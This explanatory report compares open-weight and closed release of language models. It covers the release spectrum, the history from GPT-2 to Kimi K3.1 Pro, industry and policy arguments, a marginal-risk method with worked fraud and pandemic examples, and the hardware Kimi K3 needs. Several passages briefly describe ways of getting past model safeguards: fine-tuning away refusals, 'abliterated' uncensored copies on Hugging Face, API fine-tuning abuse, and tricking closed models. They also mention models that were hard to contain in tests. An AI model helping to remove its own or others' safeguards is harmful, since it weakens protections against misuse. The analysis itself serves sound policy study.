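# Open and closed release of large language models: who can run them, and whether existing models are dangerous

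## What releasing a model's weights means, and what is disputed

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by calculating with a very large set of numbers, its weights. A developer sets these numbers through training, a long computation over huge quantities of text. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model.

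Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, while developers of closed models keep the weights and sell access. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish their weights. Anthropic keeps its own, as does OpenAI for its strongest models. Researchers, companies and legislators disagree about how many people can use a published model in practice, how much harm it could do, and how the law should treat future releases.

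### One request, sent two ways

On 23 October 2026 the programmer Simon Willison asked a new Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, so the model was closed that day. Willison used Moonshot's API, an interface through which software sends requests to a model on someone else's computers. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) prints the command he sent, which contains the web address of Moonshot's servers, a key identifying the customer's account, the name of the model, and the sentence asking for the pelican.

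A server then checks the key and splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the tokens and the weights to calculate one new token, adds that token to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. In this case, the answer is code that draws the pelican. Running a trained model this way is called inference. Moonshot charged $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received.

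Willison never held the weights. What he sent was processed on machines that someone else controlled, where a developer's safeguards can work. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists what the developer of a closed model can still do after release: update the safety filters, watch for patterns of abuse, cut off a customer, or shut the whole system down.

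By 5 November Moonshot had put the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Users could then run the model themselves by downloading the files, loading them into the memory of a large enough group of machines, and starting a program that answers requests. Moonshot's sample request for the previous model, Kimi K3, published alongside the *Kimi K3 License* (Moonshot AI, 2026), looks much like the one Willison sent, with a model name and a message, but it goes to the address of the user's own machine. The inference is the same calculation as before, but Moonshot doesn't issue a key, send a bill or receive the request.

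Self-hosting, as this is called, also lets the user change the model. One way is fine-tuning, a short round of additional training on a small set of examples. A clinic might fine-tune a model on medical notes so that it writes them better. Someone else might fine-tune it on full answers to questions that the developer trained it to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Any filter that ran on the developer's servers is not included in the download.

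Customers can also use an open model without running it themselves. An organisation with suitable machines, called a host, can download the weights, run the model, and sell access through its own API. When the weights of Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, seven hosts were already offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). For the customer, this feels just like using a closed model. But the host, rather than the developer, decides what to log and filter, and a customer turned away by one host can try another.

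### The range of release options

Open and closed release are the two ends of a scale. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from systems that nobody outside the developer can access to systems with every component public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar scale with seven levels. The table draws on both.

| Release option | What a user can do | What the developer still controls | Example |
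|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing, unless employed by the developer | Everything | Google's Flamingo |
| App or website | Type requests and read the answers | Filters, monitoring, accounts, withdrawal of the model | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Build the model into other software | The same, plus limits on the rate of requests | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| API with fine-tuning | Adapt the model without holding its weights | The same, plus the choice of which training examples to accept | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
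| Restricted download | Run and alter the model, once approved | Who gets a first copy | Meta's LLaMA, as first released |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | Licence terms, so far as anyone enforces them | DeepSeek R1 |
| Full open source | Also study the data and code, and rebuild the model | Next to nothing | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

The upper rows differ only gradually. The large change comes when the weights leave the developer's machines, because the developer loses the filters, the monitoring and the ability to shut the model off all at once. Solaiman warned in February 2023 that restricted download was unreliable as a technical barrier, since an approved user can send the files to someone else. Fine-tuning through an API can also be misused. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts how researchers used it to strip the protections from a closed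 model, though a developer who discovers this can close the account.

Any closed model can become open later, even one its developer has retired, but an open model cannot become closed again. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, treats this as a defining feature of open weights. Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users but does not affect copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere.

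"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", though many people use them interchangeably. Strictly, an open-source model comes with enough code and information about its training data for others to study and rebuild it, under a licence that does not restrict use. DeepSeek (2025) announced its R1 model as "fully open-source", but OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1* records that the company documented little about the training data beyond their size. NVIDIA lists the training data for Kimi K3 as undisclosed, and Willison credits its developer, Moonshot, for calling the model open-weight. Missing training data are a serious problem for a scientist who wants to reproduce or audit a model, but matter much less to someone who only wants to run it or remove its safeguards, so the disputes about danger are mostly about the weights.

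### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", as quoted in ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). The company released the model in stages. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters (roughly, weights), came out in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

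OpenAI paused between releases to allow time for research. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that it could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, and the largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 of the version already public. In its November announcement, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It had also learned that withholding the model had limits, because by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

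Meta tried the restricted download in February 2023, offering its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within days the full model was on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023) describes the leak, which began on the message board 4chan, and the argument it set off. In June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive in a letter published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). They granted that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field. But they complained that LLaMA would now be permanently available to criminals, whereas a company can correct a centralised model after abuse comes to light. They asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers an API instead.

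On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, with no staged release or approved list, and opened an API to the model the same day. It claimed that R1 performed on a par with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. Soon afterwards Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). OpenAI changed course that August. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) presented two models, the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. This time OpenAI tested for potential misuse before release by fine-tuning the larger model on biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might. It found that the altered versions stayed below the level it classes as "high" capability.

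Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (Beijing government, *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, 2026) and published its weights on 27 July (Lv, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in the autumn, and its weights also came out less than two weeks after its API. OpenAI had taken nine months to release the full weights of GPT-2. The Kimi models have 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 1,800 times as many as GPT-2. Willison thought K3.1 Pro was the first model with open or soon-to-be-open weights to score so high against the best closed models.

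### The three claims

Anyone may download an open model, but running it requires suitable hardware, as Solaiman pointed out in 2023. News reports usually explain the term as meaning that anyone can run the model. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, for example, describes an open-weight model as one that anyone can download and run "on their own infrastructure". That can be true of one open model and false of another. The smaller gpt-oss model needs 16 gigabytes of memory, while Kimi K3's files come to 1.56 terabytes, nearly a hundred times as much. Tse and colleagues infer that the risk of misuse of the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. However, people without the hardware can still use such a model through a host, under whatever rules the host applies. Working out who can use a given model therefore takes market records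 on hosting as well as hardware calculations.

The claim that *existing models are not dangerous* covers more models over time, because "existing" means already available to the public when a rule takes effect. The claim was far safer to make about LLaMA in 2023 than it is about Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also needs a standard of comparison, usually marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what closed models, other open models and ordinary tools already allow. A model that helps a fraudster may add little risk if ten others help just as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable when measured against the last, can add up to a large one.

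The evidence on whether existing models are dangerous comes from benchmark tests of what models can do, controlled experiments on what people achieve with them, and reports of actual attacks. In cyber benchmark tests, for example, the UK AI Security Institute found DeepSeek's V4-Pro comparable to a closed model five months older. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor quoted by Zhang, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes a similar point about reported incidents. It cites no known widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models as of mid-2025, but does not treat that as proof of safety.

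*Future models need regulation, while existing ones should stay legal.* In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on communications policy, took an early official position close to this. It found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor models and to act as they grew more capable. The claim is about what the state ought to do, so test scores cannot settle it. It has to be judged on reasoned argument, especially about releases that nobody can undo, and on the legal record of what existing rules cover and whom they bind.

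People often hold the three claims together, but it is consistent to accept one and reject another. If only organisations with data-centre hardware can run the largest models, then it is false that anyone can run them, but the models may still be dangerous, because those organisations may include criminal groups and hostile states. Someone who believes that Kimi K3.1 Pro adds serious risk may still want it to stay legal, on the ground that a ban would take it from law-abiding users without removing any stored copies. Someone else may think today's models are harmless and also oppose rules for future ones, on the ground that nobody has yet shown at what point a model would become dangerous.

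## The arguments for open and for closed release

In July 2026, much of the American technology industry argued for open weights in a joint letter, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, responded publicly. Moonshot had just launched Kimi K3, and the Trump administration had been considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Nvidia's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories on 24 July, including Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. Microsoft's later copy also lists Amazon, Google and OpenAI. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 names by 2 August, which did not include Anthropic's.

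The signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, keep the market competitive, give customers control and make AI more secure. They admit that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they think a ban would be the wrong response.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He accepted the points about access and customer control and, for at least some uses, the point about competition. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), accused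 him of opposing a ban while asking the government to hobble cheaper competitors by other means.

Everyone in this exchange had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and Microsoft rents out the computers. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that developers of closed models stand to gain from tighter scrutiny of open ones. In the same article, David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of regulatory capture, meaning safety rules that end up protecting the largest companies. According to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), OpenAI's Greg Brockman praised access the day before the letter without quite saying that he opposed a ban. These interests are a good reason to examine each argument closely, but they don't make any of the arguments wrong.

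### Competition, privacy and power

A start-up or a hospital can build on an open model without paying to train one or paying top prices for every routine task. Several hosts can serve the same weights, so they have to compete on price. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, compares this with Linux, the free operating system that Android and much of cloud computing run on. Linux copied many functions of commercial systems, and the profits moved to the products built around it.

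Stout was answering Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, who thinks that open weights discourage investment in new frontier models. Stout replies that customers will keep paying for the best models if they still want them, and that if they switch, the extra quality was not worth the price. This overlooks the usual argument for patents, which is that an invention can be worth far more than it cost and still be a poor investment if rivals can copy it cheaply. How well that argument applies here depends on how much of open models' capability comes from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The letter's signatories defend distillation as a common technique, while Amodei wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

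The competition that open weights can bring is also limited. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) predicts more rivalry among the companies that build applications, but little change in the concentrated market for AI chips. Few organisations can afford to train a base model. The paper estimates that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models cost about $6 million, and leading models now cost far more. Developers of open models also usually lack the records of users' conversations that closed developers learn from.

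Privacy is a stronger argument, at least for people who can run a model themselves. A closed developer can promise not to read or hand over a customer's messages, but messages to a model on the customer's own machine never leave it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) contrasts the "parchment guarantees" of closed services with this technical assurance. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, gives the example of a dissident planning a protest overnight. If she asks ChatGPT for help, her government may later demand the records from OpenAI. She may also lack a bank card that the company accepts. A downloaded model avoids both problems.

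But Gladstein, who trains activists for the Human Rights Foundation, concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants that activists need. If the dissident uses a larger model through a host, the host can read her messages just as OpenAI could. The privacy argument therefore applies to fewer people as models grow. Kapoor and his co-authors trace the benefits and the dangers of open models to the same few properties. Privacy is the clearest example, because running a model on one's own machine hides a fraud from the police as well as a protest.

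Advocates of openness also worry about the power of closed developers, who alone decide what their models will refuse and can change the rules or the price. The commentary in AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers and public agencies rent essential tools from a handful of firms. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* similarly describes the choice as one between free yeomen and corporate serfs, but grants that open weights leave no way to keep criminals out. The letter also warns that a few closed models would be single points of failure for everyone who depends on them.

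Open weights don't remove that last danger. Tse and colleagues point out that many applications built on the same few open base models all inherit the same flaws. The developer of a closed model can fix it for every user, but a fix to an open model reaches only those who install it.

Gladstein and Amodei disagree less about authoritarian governments than they seem to. Gladstein is concerned with the tools available to citizens, and Amodei with what a state can build. Amodei notes that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Publishing or withholding other models' weights would not change that. Both can be right, and neither point gives a government a reason to forbid dissidents from downloading a model.

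### Outside research

Some research is impossible without the weights. People who study how a model works internally need to see its calculations, which an API does not show. Scientists who want to repeat an experiment need the same model, and closed developers regularly retire theirs. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project that needed a model without safety filters because it simulated how people behave online, including their toxic remarks. Some studies, such as those that trace a model's biases to their origin, also need the training data.

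The letter's signatories go further and argue that this scrutiny makes AI safer, just as it made open-source software safer. Masnick agrees, writing that people find and patch security holes sooner when anyone can read a program's code, while a company that relies on secrecy may leave them open for years.

The comparison with software holds when the person running the model wants it fixed. If researchers discover that a model writes insecure code, honest users will install the corrected version, but people who want a model's help with a weapon will keep the old version that gives it. The software precedent therefore supports the claim that outsiders will find more flaws, but gives much less reason to expect that finding them will prevent deliberate misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

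### Attackers and defenders

Attackers can use a model that is very good at finding security holes in software to break in, but defenders can use it to find and close the same holes. The letter's signatories argue that since attackers will have advanced AI anyway, defenders need models of comparable strength. Stout adds that a $200-a-month subscription to a closed model can't protect the billions of devices that need protection, whereas a free local model might check messages for fraud or review logs on all of them. In April 2026, Nathan Lambert warned in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that a broad policy against open models could leave defenders worse prepared.

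Defenders have an advantage in testing their own systems because they have access to code and logs that outsiders lack. But an attacker needs only one unpatched vulnerability, while defenders have to find every vulnerability, write the patches and wait for users to install them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a prominent commentator on AI, bases an objection on that delay. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, he argues that defenders need a better model than the attackers, and need it first, because otherwise attackers can do great damage before the patching is finished. Open release can at most make the two sides equal. He also thinks AI removes the protection that came from few talented people wanting to be criminals, since a criminal group with money can now use a model in place of the talent.

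His objection applies most strongly to an open model that is the best available. If stronger closed models exist, the defenders who can use them keep their lead. A developer can also give defenders a head start before publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI did this with its GLM-5.3 model. Z.AI first let selected security partners test the model, then offered wider access through an API, and finally published the weights. A head start of a few weeks helps a large software company more than it helps a small hospital with old machines.

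Amodei's main example is biology, where he fears the balance is much worse for defenders. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials. He argues that defending against the virus would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to deliver COVID-19 vaccines quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one study that also found that attackers have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

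In Techdirt, Masnick answers that Amodei treats AI as different from earlier software without much evidence, apart from "a bit of fear-mongering". He also complains that Anthropic uses "crying wolf" as a marketing strategy. Masnick has a point about evidence, since Amodei does not show that any existing model could do what he describes, and himself wants testing before release to settle the matter. But Amodei's example does suggest why biology might differ from software. A software patch can be copied to millions of machines in days, while a vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and injected. Masnick's precedents are about patches, so they do not refute the biological argument, which still needs testing.

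Masnick also asks why Amodei wants to stop distillation if testing would catch a dangerous model no matter how its developer made it. This is a sound objection to stopping distillation as a way to prevent misuse. But Amodei defends the measure mainly as a way to slow China's military progress, which testing before release would not do.

### Recall, safeguards and monitoring

The main argument for closed release is that nobody can recall published weights. If a developer opens a model in January and its use reveals a danger by June, the developer cannot withdraw it. The argument applies even when nobody knows whether the model is dangerous, because they may find out only after the weights are published. Zhang concludes that decisions made before an open release matter much more than those made before a closed one.

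Delaying a model's release deprives people of its benefits in the meantime. The commentary in AI Frontiers argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict them only on evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence. It compares this with speech, groceries and electricity, which governments shouldn't ration on a guess. But a government can tighten the rules for electricity after an accident, while it can't recall a model's weights once they are released. Demanding firm evidence before acting is less risky when the action will still work once the evidence comes in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that acting early may also entrench measures that don't work. A legislature can still repeal a bad law, though, so a mistaken restriction is easier to reverse than a mistaken release.

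Closed weights could also be stolen. According to the same report, there were no known confirmed thefts of a model's weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. A thief would get a stronger model than the open ones, without any published safety information.

The second argument for closed release is that people can remove an open model's safeguards. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel found thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, which are copies of open models that someone has altered to remove refusals. Hundreds of them are based on OpenAI's gpt-oss. People who want such a model can often download one instead of altering a model themselves.

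Advocates of openness reply that closed models fail as well. Users trick them into answering forbidden questions, and some developers have struggled to contain their own models in tests. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) denies that open systems are inherently less secure, and the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* cites research that found no evidence that they are more vulnerable to misuse. Yet the commentary in AI Frontiers, which supports openness even at the frontier, concedes that an open model is easier to misuse than an otherwise equal closed one, and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's access controls measurably lower several kinds of risk. Its better reply is that others can prevent harm too. For example, banks can block payments, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can check orders.

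Finally, a developer that releases a model openly gives up the ability to monitor its use. Companies that host the model still see their customers' requests, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with them to watch for abuse. Even a closed developer will often struggle to tell good use from bad, because a request to find security holes in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker.

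Stout argues that governments should "police the API" because the firm providing access is best placed to notice abuse. He is writing about closed laboratories that let rivals distil their models. But if he is right, his argument also counts against open release, because people can use a downloaded model without going through such a firm.

### The marginal risk framework

By early 2024 researchers had published many warnings about open models, and sceptics had answered that criminals could already do most of what the warnings described. Kapoor and colleagues proposed comparing such claims by marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing technology already allows, for one kind of misuse at a time. A model that explains how a dangerous virus spreads adds little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia.

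Their method has six steps, which they applied to fake sexual images of real people, among other cases.

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is individuals or online groups making images of people they know, or of celebrities.
2. Describe the risk without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
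3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can take the images down, and a non-profit organisation, Stop NCII, coordinates removals between them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. A user can fine-tune an open image model on one particular person, and others can then use the result without any skill. Closed developers can block such requests. Reported cases had already caused clear harm.
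5. Ask how well society could defend itself against the addition. The models run on ordinary laptops and even phones, so stopping their spread is hopeless, but authorities can still act against models made specially for this purpose and against those who share the images.
6. State what is uncertain and what the analysis assumes. Even if future models had perfect safeguards, people would go on misusing the old ones.

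Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for security holes, because tools for this had existed for years, defenders could use the new models too, and nobody had shown that criminals had succeeded with open ones. They stated that they were assuming better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Models have since become far better at finding security holes, so the 2024 judgement cannot be applied to Kimi K3 without reassessing the risk.

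The team also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six left out steps, often the comparison with existing risks or defences, so they could not show by themselves that open models added any risk. Nor did the gaps show that the risks were small. Researchers who seemed to disagree about danger had sometimes examined different steps of the same question.

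*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. Tse and colleagues describe more exactly what to compare. They argue that developers should test the most dangerous version that a skilled attacker could make from the weights, rather than just the version they publish. Developers should also distinguish four groups of users: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources close to those of an AI company. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, giving ordinary users a model they could not have made themselves.

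### A worked example

A simple formula makes it easier to see where people disagree. It leaves out the benefits of release, including any crimes that defenders prevent with the model.

*Added harm = people who would misuse the model × share able to run it or find a willing host × rise in their chance of success × damage per success*

The numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose 10,000 people a year would try to use an open model for fraud, and each successful fraud costs its victim $100,000. The "rise" is how much higher a fraudster's chance of success is with this model than with the best alternative.

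| | 1% can run it or find a host | 50% can run it or find a host |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success rises by 0.1 percentage points | 0.1 extra frauds a year, $10,000 | 5 extra frauds, $500,000 |
| Chance of success rises by 2 percentage points | 2 extra frauds, $200,000 | 100 extra frauds, $10 million |

In the dispute about hosting, someone who believes that only large organisations can use the model will choose the left-hand column, and someone who believes that hosts will serve almost anybody will choose the right-hand one, which multiplies the harm by 50 in this example. People who disagree about danger will choose different rows or assume different amounts of damage per success. Two people can therefore agree entirely about what the model can do and still reach very different totals if they disagree about who can use it.

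Averaging the risk over everybody can mislead. A criminal group with its own data centre probably has skilled staff already, so the model may raise its chance of success only slightly, but its frauds may be much larger. A beginner may gain more from the model but have no way to run it. It is safer to calculate the risk for each group separately and add the results, and the four groups that Tse and colleagues describe are well suited to this.

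Rare disasters can have a large expected harm even when they are very unlikely. Suppose that only 20 people would try to start a pandemic, that 10% of them could use the model, and that it raised their chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. The expected number of extra attacks is 0.002, or one chance in 500. If an attack did a trillion dollars of damage, the expected harm would be $2 billion, 200 times the worst figure in the table. Most likely no extra attack would happen, and a record without attacks would look the same whether or not the model helped. But if the model doesn't raise the chance of success, it adds no expected harm, however destructive a pandemic would be. The biological argument therefore depends on measuring a small increase in the chance of success, which researchers can attempt with experiments but not with a list of past incidents.

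### Many small additions

Comparing each new model only with existing tools can miss harm that builds up over several releases. Nobody can withdraw an open release, so each model becomes one of the existing tools with which the next is compared. Suppose ten open models come out one after another, and each raises a fraudster's chance of success by half a percentage point over the one before. With the same 10,000 people, half of them able to use each model, every release adds 25 frauds and $2.5 million of harm a year. A rule that blocked any release adding more than $3 million a year would allow all ten. Together, they would raise fraudsters' success rate by 5 percentage points, adding 250 frauds and $25 million of harm a year.

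OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than other existing models. Özcan and colleagues call such a standard "a moving target", and note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, but without comparable evaluations. Each developer could cite the others' models to argue that its own added little danger.

Each of these judgments could also be correct. If nine models are already public, blocking the tenth prevents only the last $2.5 million of harm, and users lose all its benefits. The marginal test works for a developer deciding on a single release, but it fails as a policy for the whole series because someone has to assess the combined effect of all the releases.

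A fair estimate of the harm caused by open models depends on what would have happened in the same years without open releases, which nobody can observe. Comparing every model with the tools available at a fixed date, such as 2023, would attribute to open models some harm that would have happened without them. Closed models and ordinary criminal software have also improved since then, as have defences.

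Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review how far risk has risen across releases. They also propose matching each model's precautions to how it compares with the best closed models, with intensive checks for a model that exceeds them and light ones for a model well behind. Under this second rule alone, if closed models improved quickly, an open model that needed intensive checks in January could qualify for light ones in December, though it could do the same damage. The better closed models might do little to help a criminal, if their safeguards worked. Tse and colleagues limit this problem by keeping "red lines", outcomes such as serious help with a biological attack that rule out release however capable competing models are. They would set these lines at a lower level of ability for open models than for closed ones, because developers cannot add safeguards to an open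 model after release.

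## What it takes to run a large model

The harm in the fraud example depended heavily on how many people could run the model or find someone to host it. The number of people who can run a model themselves depends on the memory, speed and money it requires. Published figures are enough to calculate all three for Kimi K3.

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In 92 of its 93 layers, a small router picks 16 of 896 blocks of weights, called experts, for each token. The active parameters are the weights used to produce one token. The next token may use different experts, so the machine has to keep all of them in memory. The total parameter count therefore determines how much memory K3 needs, and the active count mostly determines how fast it can run.

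### Memory

Moonshot stores most of K3's weights in 4 bits each. Storing weights in fewer bits to save memory is called quantization, and it usually lowers quality somewhat because most developers train in 16 bits and round the weights afterwards. *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* (Dugan, 2026) explains that Moonshot rounded the weights to 4 bits during training, so the model learned to work with them and the 4-bit files are the full-quality version.

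Storing 2.8 trillion weights at 4 bits (half a byte) each should take 1.4 terabytes, but the published files take 1.56. The chipmaker AMD (2026) went through all 497,220 blocks of numbers in the files, and its figures account for the difference. Only the experts that the router chooses among are stored in 4 bits, and each group of 32 of their weights shares an 8-bit scaling number, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight. Moonshot left nearly everything else, including the layers that relate each token to earlier ones, in 16 bits.

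| Part of Kimi K3 | Parameters | Bits per weight | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts chosen by the router | 2,723 billion | 4.25 | 1,446 GB |
| Everything else | about 57 billion | 16 | 114 GB |
| Whole model | about 2,780 billion | 4.5 on average | 1,561 GB |

For the model to run at full speed, all of this has to fit in the memory of GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations. A standard server holds eight of them. Eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs have a total of 1,536 GB, as the small hosting company Umans points out in *Kimi K3 from day zero*. That is 25 GB too little even before anyone sends a request. Eight GPUs with 288 GB each, such as NVIDIA's B300 or AMD's MI355X, have 2,304 GB, which leaves about 740 GB for users' conversations and the software's own needs.

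In practice, it takes 32 of the older H100s, which have 80 GB each, although 20 would have enough memory. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, explains why. The serving software cuts every layer into equal slices, one for each GPU, so the number of GPUs must divide evenly into both the layer's 96 attention heads and its width of 7,168 numbers. The largest number that divides both is 32. The next largest is 16, and 16 H100s have only 1,280 GB, which is too little to hold the model.

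SGLang's *Kimi K3*, the instructions for one of the main programs for serving models, gives similar counts for other GPUs.

| GPU | Memory each | GPUs for Kimi K3 | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 32 | 2,560 GB |
| H200 | 141 GB | 16 | 2,256 GB |
| B200 | 192 GB | 16 | 3,072 GB |
| B300 or MI355X | 288 GB | 8 | 2,304 GB |

These are the minimums for getting the model to answer. vLLM, another widely used serving program, also needs at least eight of the largest GPUs, but vLLM's *Kimi K3* recommends several eight-GPU machines for production traffic. According to *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, Moonshot recommends 64 or more GPUs.

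Retraining the model takes even more hardware. Dugan notes that the 4-bit format is meant for inference and that fine-tuning requires higher precision. At 16 bits, the weights alone would take 5.6 terabytes, or twenty 288 GB GPUs. This requirement protects K3's safeguards less than it might seem to, because other ways of altering a model need less hardware, and one group can do the work and publish the result for everyone else.

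### Long conversations and many users

While a model generates text, the machine stores data about the earlier tokens in the conversation so that it doesn't have to reprocess them. In many models this data grows with each token in every layer. In K3 it grows in only 24 of the 93 layers, and the other 69 store a summary of fixed size. Each of the 24 layers stores 576 numbers per token, so at one byte per number a token takes about 14 kilobytes. A conversation of 10,000 tokens takes 0.14 GB, plus roughly 0.4 GB for the fixed summaries. One that fills K3's limit of about a million tokens, enough for several long books, takes about 15 GB.

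Dugan estimates that an eight-GPU server with 600 GB of free memory could hold about 40 conversations of the maximum length, or 600 of 8,000 tokens each. This assumes that the server stores each conversation once. In the set-up AMD describes, every GPU keeps its own copy of each conversation, so one of maximum length takes 116 GB across the server, and only about seven fit.

Such choices made a large difference when Umans tried K3 on two servers with 16 B200s in all. The first setup could safely handle only two simultaneous sessions of long tasks with tools, and it stalled at four. On the same hardware, a different program that spread each conversation's notes over all 16 GPUs had room for about 150 sessions of 150,000 tokens each. A company with good engineers can therefore serve far more people from its machines than a newcomer who uses the first setup that works.

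### Speed

To produce a token for one user, the machine has to read every active weight from memory once. The calculations are quick by comparison, so the time it takes to read the weights sets a ceiling:

*Tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ data read per token*

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that the chips can read from memory per second. AMD's figures imply that the machine has to read about 137 GB per token. The 16 experts used in each layer, out of 896, account for 26 GB, and the 16-bit parts, nearly all of which are used for every token, account for 111 GB. Multiplying the 104 billion active parameters by the average size of a weight in the files gives only 58 GB, which is far too low because the average is dominated by experts that are not used for that token.

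AMD's MI355X GPU can read 8 terabytes a second, so eight of them can read 64. Each token requires reading 137 GB, which gives a ceiling of about 470 tokens a second for one user. AMD's set-up copies some of the weights onto every GPU instead of splitting them, which lowers the ceiling to about 290. Umans cites another company, Wafer, which measured 118 tokens a second on this hardware.

Much of the remaining gap comes from communication. The GPUs have to combine their results in every layer, and they wait for one another while they do. According to Hyperstack, vLLM's developers measured 111 tokens a second on eight of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs and 118 on sixteen, so doubling the bandwidth made the model only 6% faster.

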